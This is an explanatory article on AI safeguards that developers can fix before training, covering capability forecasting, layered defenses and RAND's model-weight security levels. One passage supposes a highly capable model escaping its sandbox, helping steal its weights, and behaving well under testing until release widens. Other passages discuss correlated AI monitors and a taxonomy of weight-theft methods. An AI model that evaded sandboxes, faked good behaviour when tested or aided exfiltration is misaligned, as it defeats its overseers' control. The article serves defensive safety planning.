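# AI safeguards that can be fixed before training, whatever the model turns out to do

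## The argument that a model's hazards cannot be known before training

A safeguard fixed in advance is a control on an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer or regulator settles before training begins, without test results from the finished model. Examples include guarding the computer files that will hold the model and leaving certain subjects out of its training material. In a common picture of AI safety, engineers instead build a model, test it, and then decide what precautions it needs. They wait because developers discover much of what a modern AI model can do only after they have built it, so any earlier review of its dangers can look like a waste of time.

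### How a model gets its abilities

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made up of simple units in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. Every connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights or more, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

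Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output (called the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, each example is a piece of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

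*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the network is trained on a huge, varied dataset for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning is shorter and adapts the pretrained model, for example by training it further on a narrower dataset or by rewarding outputs that people prefer.

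No programmer writes down how a neural network should translate French or find a bug in code. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) contrasted ordinary software, which people write as explicit instructions, with neural networks, whose behavior comes from "inscrutable weights learned by gradient optimizers". A reviewer can read an ordinary program before anyone runs it, but before a training run there is only a design for the layers, a dataset, a rule for measuring error and a budget, none of which lists the abilities the model will have.

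Models acquire these abilities indirectly. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives the example of predicting what a character in a story will say next. It helps to separate what has happened in the story from what the character knows. Training therefore favors weights that track this difference, even though the objective is only to predict the next word.

### The argument in premises

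The unpredictability argument turns these facts into a case against early review:

1. A model's hazards depend on what it learns in training.
2. Nobody can read what it will learn off the training plan.
3. A hazard review has to identify the hazards before it can do anything about them.
4. A hazard review held before training is therefore futile.

Some developers have come close to making this argument themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. It also quotes another developer's remark that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Both remarks are about finished models. If engineers miss things in a model they can test, a committee that has only the plan for a model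 is in an even worse position to foresee its hazards. Neither speaker went on to call early precautions pointless, though, and the second remark comes from a passage about working to prevent foreseeable risks before release.

A model's hazards depend on what it learns, but also on where it runs and who uses it. A model that can write working attack code poses a different danger on a sealed machine than on one with internet access, and a different danger again when a criminal uses it, even though it has learned the same things in each case.

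### Smooth totals and surprising particulars

The argument rests mainly on the claim that a training plan does not reveal what a model will learn. The classic evidence is from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). The paper starts with the model's loss, which is highly predictable. As developers add computation, data and weights in the right proportions, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. A developer can therefore predict roughly what loss a given budget will produce.

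Performance on particular tasks did not improve so smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time if they had fewer than 6 billion weights. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher model below 6 billion weights scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 25%. The version with 280 billion weights scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared the two patterns to the weather, which is harder to predict from day to day than as a seasonal average. One task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change fast while overall performance barely changes.

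They also pointed out that even after training, an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to type the input that brings it out, because a language model accepts any text. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

A year later Anderljung and colleagues applied these observations to policy, calling them the "unexpected capabilities problem". A capability here is something a model can do when someone makes it try, whether or not it normally does it. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise without warning and go undetected, both during development and after release. Part of their case was that users keep adding to what a model can do. People fine-tune it on new data, connect it to search engines and calculators, or find that it solves more problems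 when asked to reason step by step. A forecast that considers only the original model would miss these added capabilities.

### Whether the jumps are real

The models in those studies are long out of date, and researchers have since disputed what the jumps meant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the dispute to two papers. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from how researchers measure performance.

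*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mechanism in one line. Let $Z_s$ be a model's underlying score at scale $s$, and let $\tau$ be the pass mark. A pass-or-fail benchmark reports

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau),$$

the probability of clearing the mark. This can shoot up while the underlying score only creeps. Suppose a correct answer needs ten tokens in a row, all of them right, and the chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time passes 0.6% of the questions. At 80% per token it passes 11%, and at 95% it passes 60%. Someone who plotted only the passes would report a breakthrough, and someone who plotted accuracy per token would see steady improvement.

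This is a good objection, and it probably rules out some of the early examples, but not all of them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports studies in which sharp jumps survived a switch to continuous metrics, and others in which performance on a task stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell past a certain level. A smoother metric also helps only a forecaster who already knows which task to measure, and the unpredictability argument is partly about tasks that nobody has thought of measuring. Pass-or-fail is also sometimes the measure that matters, because an attack on a computer system that gets nine steps out of ten right does not get in.

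The word "emergence" has confused the dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use it for sudden jumps in accuracy and others for any ability that a model acquired without explicit training for it. The scoring objection applies only to the first meaning, because an ability can grow smoothly and still be one that no one intended or looked for.

### How well forecasts work now

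Forecasting has improved since 2022, although the results depend a good deal on what the forecaster has to start from.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no usable trend. Seemingly minor details also mattered. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one laboratory's set-up and an erratic one in another's.

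A team at Apple got a much better result a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments and found that a simple law described accuracy on twelve well-known benchmarks:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and $C$ is the computation used in training, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fit separately for each benchmark. As $C$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The researchers fit the law on smaller runs and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and the largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics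 problems. That range is useful because Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

But the Apple team fit the law only to runs that already scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. So the law predicts how an ability will grow once it has appeared. It can't make a prediction when every model so far scores zero, which is the case that matters most in a hazard review. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, but it also extrapolates from accuracy scores that researchers have already recorded during training.

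Forecasts can also go out of date as training methods change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score that the best fine-tuned models reach for a given amount of pretraining computation. They fitted the estimate on older models, and it held up well for newer ones on four of six benchmarks. On hard mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it, so the same amount of pretraining computation was producing more ability than before. A reviewer who approved a training run based on its planned computation could have predicted the model's general knowledge correctly but underestimated its mathematical ability.

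*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. Because loss is fairly predictable, a developer can estimate a planned model's abilities before training it, but only if someone has already trained and tested a model at that loss. A developer aiming for a lower loss than anyone has reached before has no such model for comparison.

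Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent example involving a dangerous ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it strikingly capable at computer security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on such tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and places the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit known software weaknesses, and Epoch AI found it less clear how far the model had advanced in discovering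 new ones.

This case can support either side. The model's skill was a by-product and came earlier than the trend suggested, which fits the argument that hazards are unpredictable. But there was already a trend, and Anderljung and colleagues had listed offensive cyber capabilities as a possible danger three years before. People could therefore have foreseen the kind of hazard, but not when it would appear. Bengio and colleagues also write that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge", and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are.

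A training plan reveals a fair amount about abilities that researchers already measure, less about when a new one will appear, and very little about any that nobody has listed. It is therefore an overstatement to say that the plan reveals nothing about what a model will learn, but enough uncertainty remains for the argument to be plausible.

### Precautions that do not need the hazard named

The argument's weak point is its premise that a review must identify a model's hazards before it can do anything about them. A list of the finished model's abilities will have gaps if it is written before training. But a review can also choose precautions, and the premise is false for that task because some precautions work the same way whatever the model can do. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, so preventing the theft protects against the misuse of any of them,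 including those its developer never noticed.

Anderljung and colleagues did much to publicize how unpredictable capabilities are, and they saw that uncertainty as a reason to regulate a model throughout its life, starting with its development. They wanted safeguards at release to have some chance of covering unknown dangers as well as known ones, and they noted that many of their proposals apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

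Early decisions may matter more than late ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in development. That figure is not about neural networks, and they also warn that older safety methods may not carry over to them, so it is suggestive at best. But some early decisions in AI do matter more because they are hard to undo. A developer cannot take back weights that strangers have already downloaded, and removing a document from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

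The safeguards that a developer or government can fix in advance fall into five families. Weight security protects the files that contain the trained model from theft. Data filtering removes material on a chosen hazardous subject from the training data before training. Limits on affordances, the things a model is able to do or reach, withhold internet access, tools or passwords, or confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A compute cap forbids training above a stated number of FLOP. Restricted and staged release controls who may use the model and expands access in stages, with a decision between them.

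None of these safeguards requires a forecast of everything the model will do, but they differ in how much foresight they need. Weight security requires little more than the judgment that the model may be worth stealing. Data filtering requires someone to name the subject, such as dangerous work with viruses, but not the particular ability the model might gain from it. Whoever sets a compute cap needs some idea of what models above it might be able to do.

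## What it means for a safeguard not to depend on what the model can do

A developer can choose a safeguard before training and still find that it fails on the finished model. Calling a safeguard "capability-independent" hides this possibility, because the term runs together three questions:

1. Can someone specify the safeguard before training?
2. Can they decide how strict to make it without estimating the model's abilities?
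3. Will it hold however able the model proves to be?

A developer can decide before training, for example, that a model will run only inside a sandbox, so the answer to the first question is yes. It is harder to decide how strong the sandbox should be. It could be ordinary software that blocks certain actions, or a separate machine with no network hardware, and choosing between them requires at least a rough idea of what the model might break through. The answer to the third question is no, because a model that is good enough at finding software flaws may find one in the sandbox.

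The second question hardly arises for some safeguards. For example, a developer either publishes a model's weights or keeps them private, so there is no level to set. But a model with private weights can still do damage through the developer's own service, so the third question remains open.

If the answer to the first question is yes, the strict unpredictability argument fails. Developers could stop forecasting and testing only if the answer to the third question were also yes, which is much rarer.

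### Choosing early and staying below a limit

Let $s$ be a safeguard or set of safeguards, let $c$ be the abilities the model turns out to have, and let $R(s,c)$ be the risk that remains when a model with abilities $c$ operates under $s$. Anyone can fix a safeguard in advance, because that only means choosing $s$ before seeing $c$.

A capability-triggered safeguard takes effect only when tests show that a model has reached a stated level of ability, so $s$ depends on a measurement of $c$. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes this as its members' typical approach. They test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

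Someone who fixes $s$ in advance and wants a guarantee needs it to satisfy

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R(s,c) \le r,$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of abilities that the model might plausibly have and $r$ is the highest acceptable risk. A single choice of $s$ has to keep the risk below $r$ for every member of $\mathcal{C}$, including the worst.

Suppose a developer must commit a fixed safety budget before training, and can spend most of it on either screening users or isolating the model. The figures below are invented and give the chance of a serious incident in a year.

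| Most of the budget goes to | Modest abilities | High abilities | Very high abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening users | 0.2% | 1% | 12% |
| Isolating the model | 0.8% | 0.9% | 3% |

With a limit of 1%, both plans are acceptable if the model's abilities are modest or high, but neither is if they are very high. A cautious developer would pick isolation because its worst case is better, though the other plan would have been slightly better if the model's abilities turned out to be modest.

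Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives a way to measure how wrong. He was writing about models whose training data may not match the world they are used in. He labels the unknown mismatch $\theta$, the risk of a model $h$ as $R(h,\theta)$, and the risk of the best model for a known $\theta$ as $R^*(\theta)$. A designer can then look for the $h$ that minimizes

$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr),$$

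which is the most that not knowing $\theta$ could cost. The same formula works with safeguards in place of $h$ and abilities in place of $\theta$. In the table, isolation is never more than 0.6 percentage points worse than the better plan, while screening can be 9 points worse. But a small gap is not the same as a small risk. For a very able model isolation is the better plan, and the risk is still three times the limit.

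A developer who has a forecast, but doesn't fully trust it, can do something between relying on it and assuming the worst. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for controlling how AI systems respond to dangerous requests, uses a weighted mix of the two. Adapted to the choice of a safeguard, it is

$$K(s) = (1-d)\,\bar{R}(s) + d\,\max_{c} R(s,c).$$

Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average risk according to the forecast and $d$ is the weight given to the possibility that the forecast is wrong. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of modest abilities, 25% of high and 5% of very high, the average risk under isolation is 0.94%, just inside the limit. With $d$ at 10%, the result is 1.14%, which is over the limit. Raising $d$ never lowers the result, so a developer can't get a looser standard by admitting more doubt about the forecast.

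How hard the limit is to meet depends on which models $\mathcal{C}$ includes. If it includes a model that can defeat any safeguard, the only way to meet a low limit is not to train the model. If it leaves out very able models, the limit is much easier to meet, but someone has to justify leaving them out. So the reviewer still needs some foresight about the model's abilities, but only an upper bound on them rather than a complete list.

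Some safeguards work by changing $\mathcal{C}$. A compute cap, if it works, keeps developers from producing a very able model, so the right-hand column of the table no longer applies, but it would not make such a model safer. Data filtering is similar but targets particular abilities. Weight security, limits on affordances and restricted release leave the model's abilities unchanged and are meant to lower the risk from those abilities, whatever they are.

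A strict enough cap would satisfy almost any limit. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider the rule "let's only build 2010-level AI". Systems of that era could not cause a catastrophe, so the rule would be safe if everyone followed it. They reject it because its "safety tax", meaning what a developer gives up to be safe (mostly performance), is so high that many developers will refuse to follow the rule. A proposal therefore has to keep $R(s,c)$ low without requiring developers to give up more than they will accept, which rules out most easy answers.

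### Four strategies from older engineering

Engineers in other fields have long had to protect people from failures they could not foresee. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups, which Varshney later applied to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. In Varshney's example, an airship builder who replaces hydrogen with a gas that doesn't burn removes the hazard, while one who keeps the hydrogen depends on equipment to prevent ignition. Safety reserves are spare strength, as when engineers design a bridge to bear twice the heaviest load they expect. Safe failure means that a system remains safe when it stops working as intended. Examples are electrical fuses and the dead man's switch that stops a train when the driver lets go.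 Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and warning signs.

Varshney defines safety as reducing both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. This definition draws on decision theory's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they don't and may not even know what all the outcomes are.

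Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains how a physical precaution can cover both dangers whose probabilities engineers can estimate and dangers whose probabilities they can't. Engineers add spare strength to a structure partly in case loads are heavier or materials weaker than expected, which they can often describe with probabilities. They also add it in case their theory is wrong or the structure fails in a way nobody knew about, and they have no probabilities for those. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the calculations, lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per expected life saved. Hansson would keep them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

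The same reasoning supports putting safeguards on a model that forecasters expect to be harmless. But it has no obvious limit, because whenever a precaution is left out, a critic can say that the calculation behind that choice may be wrong.

Varshney was thinking of systems that help with medical diagnoses, loans and prison sentences, and for inherently safe design he mainly suggested using models that people can interpret. The five families of AI safeguard fit his four strategies only loosely.

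Data filtering is the safeguard closest to inherently safe design. It keeps hazardous material out of the training data, much as filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen avoids using a flammable gas. Unlike the airship, though, a filtered model can still acquire what was left out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may work out dangerous information by combining harmless information, and that users can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or including the material in a prompt.

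A compute cap is a kind of safety reserve if regulators set it well below the point at which models become dangerous. Bridge engineers know roughly what load would break a bridge and can set a limit below it, but nobody has an equivalent figure for training computation. The cap could also count as inherently safe design under a different scheme, from the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which divides safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural. Its inherent category includes reducing a hazard as well as eliminating it.

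Limits on affordances use two of the strategies. Withholding internet access removes a route to harm, much as the airship builder removes the hydrogen. A sandbox is closer to safe failure, because it is meant to limit the damage after other safeguards have failed. However, a sandbox is harder to get right than a fuse, because a model might search for ways around it.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that handing a doubtful case to a person works only when there is time for that person to respond. For systems that act within milliseconds, the only suitable fallback is an automatic stop, such as a dead man's switch.

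Weight security fits the four strategies worst, because staff vetting and audits are procedural but encryption and locked-down hardware are part of the design. The strategies also come mainly from accident prevention, and a thief, unlike a corroding bolt, adapts to the inspection schedule.

Staged release is a procedural safeguard with an element of safe failure, because a problem may appear while few people are using the model, and the developer can then stop expanding access. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer limit access this way. In 2016, Varshney listed openness itself as a procedural safeguard, on the grounds that outsiders can inspect open-source code and open data for hazards. Publishing weights also allows inspection, but it lets anyone alter the model.

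### Several layers with one weakness

Because individual safeguards fail, developers usually combine several. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, current techniques for managing AI risk are all flawed, but layering them can give much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons.

Suppose there are three layers, each fails 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all three fail together. If the failures are independent, that happens in $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ of cases, or 0.1%. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a single cause defeats all three layers at once, and that in the other 98% they fail independently as before. The chance of total failure becomes

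$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.02098,$$

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

Eslamimehr proves the general version. If $\gamma$ is the probability of the common cause and $p_i$ is the chance that layer $i$ fails without it, then

$$P(\text{all fail}) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_i p_i.$$

In the example, adding a fourth layer like the others only lowers the total failure rate from 2.10% to 2.01%, and making each of the three original layers ten times as reliable lowers it to 2.00%. Halving the probability of the common cause lowers it to 1.1%. A developer who knows nothing about how the failures are related can promise only that all the layers will fail together no more often than the most reliable layer fails, which here is 10% of the time.

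The assumption of independence matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, which is no better than using one technique.

High capability is a plausible common cause of failure because it can weaken very different safeguards in the same model, even ones that look separate on a diagram. A model that is exceptionally good at computer security might break out of its sandbox and also help someone steal its weights. If it reasons well enough, it might reconstruct some of the knowledge that its developer filtered out. It might also recognize when people are testing it and behave well until the developer has widened its release.

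This kind of dependence is hard to detect beforehand. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time on ordinary models and almost always on a rare, extremely able one. Engineers testing the layers on ordinary models would correctly measure the 10% and find that the failures were independent. They would have no reason to suspect a common cause until they had a model able enough to trigger it. For real AI safeguards, even the failure rates of single layers are poorly known. Bengio and colleagues report that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI.

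Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as people intend. They judged that extreme or sudden growth in ability would undermine four of the seven, and were unsure about a fifth. One reason is that several techniques rely on people or weaker models to judge a model's output, and those judges may not understand what a much more capable model is doing. The analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and governance controls, which they consider promising additions because these controls work so differently from the seven techniques.

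There is better evidence about layers in which one AI model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed substantially more often, as did models with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A second AI monitor may therefore add less protection as models improve.

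Eslamimehr's formula implies that if the probability of the common cause alone exceeds the acceptable risk, improving the individual layers cannot guarantee safety. The developer has to make the common cause rarer, for example by using layers that differ in kind. A machine with no network hardware does not share an AI monitor's blind spots, although a person can still be persuaded to carry files out of the room.

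Nuclear engineers met a similar problem in the 1960s. According to a history published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, its predecessor had treated the containment building around the reactor as the last independent barrier, expected to keep the radioactivity in even if the fuel melted. Then utilities began to order much larger reactors. These gave off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 a task force concluded that if the emergency cooling failed, melting fuel could breach the building as well, so the building was no longer an independent barrier once the core produced enough heat.

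Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test equipment differed a good deal from a real reactor, so the results were not conclusive. In June 1971, while experts still disagreed about how the cooling would behave in a full-sized accident, the regulator issued interim rules that in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate. The cap would force some plants to run at lower power.

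## Protecting the model's weights from theft

Most controls on a commercial AI model depend on the model running on its developer's computers. The developer can refuse customers, scan what users type, record their sessions, block some answers and withdraw the model. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can do none of this.

Just Security, an online journal on national security law and policy, gives an example of the control a developer could lose if its model's weights were stolen. A hacking group labeled GTG-1002 used one of Anthropic's models in its operations. Anthropic could discover the group and cut it off only because it was running the model itself. If the hackers had run their own copy, Anthropic would have had no sessions to inspect and no account to close.

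Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps that training, but the thief can fine-tune the copy until it stops refusing.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, is the standard work on preventing such thefts. It explains why weights attract thieves. Training a model is expensive, with estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen copy takes only computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of how the network's layers fit together, which a thief might infer from the weights. The loss is also permanent. RAND knew of at least one such case, and arguably two, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral that were among the most capable of their time.

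RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than other secrets. Nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers the way an engineer can memorize the design of a network. Few employees need to read the file, even though many need to use the model. Guarding the weights doesn't help if the developer publishes them.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways an attacker could gain access to a model's weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They also included methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for but whose evidence was secret. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems.

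The list has nine categories. Four of them are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing or guessing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a second, less protected copy. The other five are:

- attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that tricks the surrounding software into running code
- eavesdropping and ways into isolated networks, including reading the signals that leak from electronic equipment
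- physical access, which ranges from planting a small device to an armed break-in
- tampering with the products of suppliers
- recruiting insiders by bribery or extortion, or getting an agent hired

Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another. In a layered defense, an attacker has to get through every layer on the path to the weights, but the attacker also chooses the path. Suppose there are ten independent paths. Nine have a 1% chance of success and the tenth has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one works is

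$$1 - 0.99^9 \times 0.70 \approx 0.36.$$

Suppose a thief tries ten independent ways to steal a model's weights. Nine have a 1% chance of success each, and the tenth, bribing a technician, has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one works is about 36%. Blocking the first nine completely would lower this only to 30%, while halving the chance that the bribe works would lower it to about 22%. These figures are invented, but a developer with excellent software security might still lose its weights to a bribed technician for the same reason.

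RAND also asked the experts how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that thinks only about criminals could overlook them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, break-ins and what the best state hackers can do.

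RAND suspects that its ratings are too low. National security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so anyone who judges the danger by known attacks will underestimate it.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker that a system should withstand. For each level, it lists the measures that experts think are needed. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

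| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access records, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, records of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, a program to detect insider threats, two independent security layers |
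| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The biggest change at SL3 is that the developer stops trusting its own staff by default. This also helps against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop has the same access as the employee. Staff send requests to a small, carefully checked program, which runs the model and returns the result without exposing the weights. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

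At SL4 the developer also stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. One important measure is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the chip. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder can copy them then. The experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the right next step, although RAND judged that it was not ready for full-scale use as of mid-2024.

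RAND requires two, four and then eight independent layers of security because attackers may know of flaws that nobody else has found. The extra layers help only if they do not share a flaw.

Experts disagree about how much confidence the upper levels deserve. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise, which RAND offers as a guide rather than a full standard. RAND also concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

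### Planning for the highest level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a draft of what SL5 would involve, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with security staff from AI companies, data centers and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a special effort, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

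The attacker in the draft's threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure.

RAND assumed that developers need to offer their best models over the internet, which makes them hard to isolate. Thiergart and colleagues plan mainly for a company whose models do its AI research. Such a company may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it can afford to disconnect the model from the internet.

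The design has two networks, one inside the other. The outer network has no connection to the outside world, although it can link several sites through encrypted lines. It contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and every system that has to read them directly, such as the machines that train and run the model. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in the enclaves, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by the model run in a confined part of the outer network.

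The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, adapted from a US government catalog of security controls. Eleven of the controls concern networks and communications, and nine concern suppliers. The other families cover access, software configuration, device identity, buildings, program management, staff, purchasing, and the integrity of software and data. The draft includes only the SL5 measures that developers must start years ahead, and it leaves the rest for later versions.

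Buildings are one reason for the long lead time. The rooms that hold protected systems need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against escaping radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. They should have no windows and may contain no wireless devices. These features are much easier to build into a new data center than to add to a finished one. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, warns that companies could end up with dozens of sites they cannot upgrade to the necessary level.

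Chips take even more planning. At SL5 an AI chip has to protect the weights even when an intruder controls the computer around it. Chip companies must design the circuits for this before manufacturing starts, so developers have to ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues found that existing chips do not meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attack.

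Anyone who enters a protected room without an escort would need the highest of five internal clearances, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. A company has to find and vet these staff, and it cannot investigate them as thoroughly as a government can. The draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 or whether developers will need classified contracts or new laws.

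A developer that orders the strongest protections against weight theft only after tests show that a model is dangerous may wait years for them. It therefore has almost no option but to decide on them before training.

### Slowing a thief down

One of the draft's controls takes advantage of the size of the weights. At the edge of each enclave, a piece of hardware limits how much data can leave per second. If $S$ is the size of the weights in bytes and $B$ is the limit in bits per second, copying them out takes at least

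$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

seconds, because there are eight bits in a byte. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or $2 \times 10^{12}$ bytes, and the limit is 10 megabits per second, or $10^7$ bits. Then

$$t = \frac{8 \times 2 \times 10^{12}}{10^7} = 1.6 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds},$$

which is about 18.5 days. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, the same theft would take less than four and a half hours.

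The thief could finish in 18.5 days only by using the whole connection, which would stop the staff's own work, and they would notice. A thief who used 5% of the capacity to avoid attention would need about a year. By then the developer might have found the intrusion or replaced the model.

A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size without losing much of the model's ability would need 4.6 days instead of 18.5. If a company kept copies in ten enclaves with separate limits, a thief inside all of them could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in less than two days. The limit therefore has to allow for compression and the number of copies as well as the size of the file.

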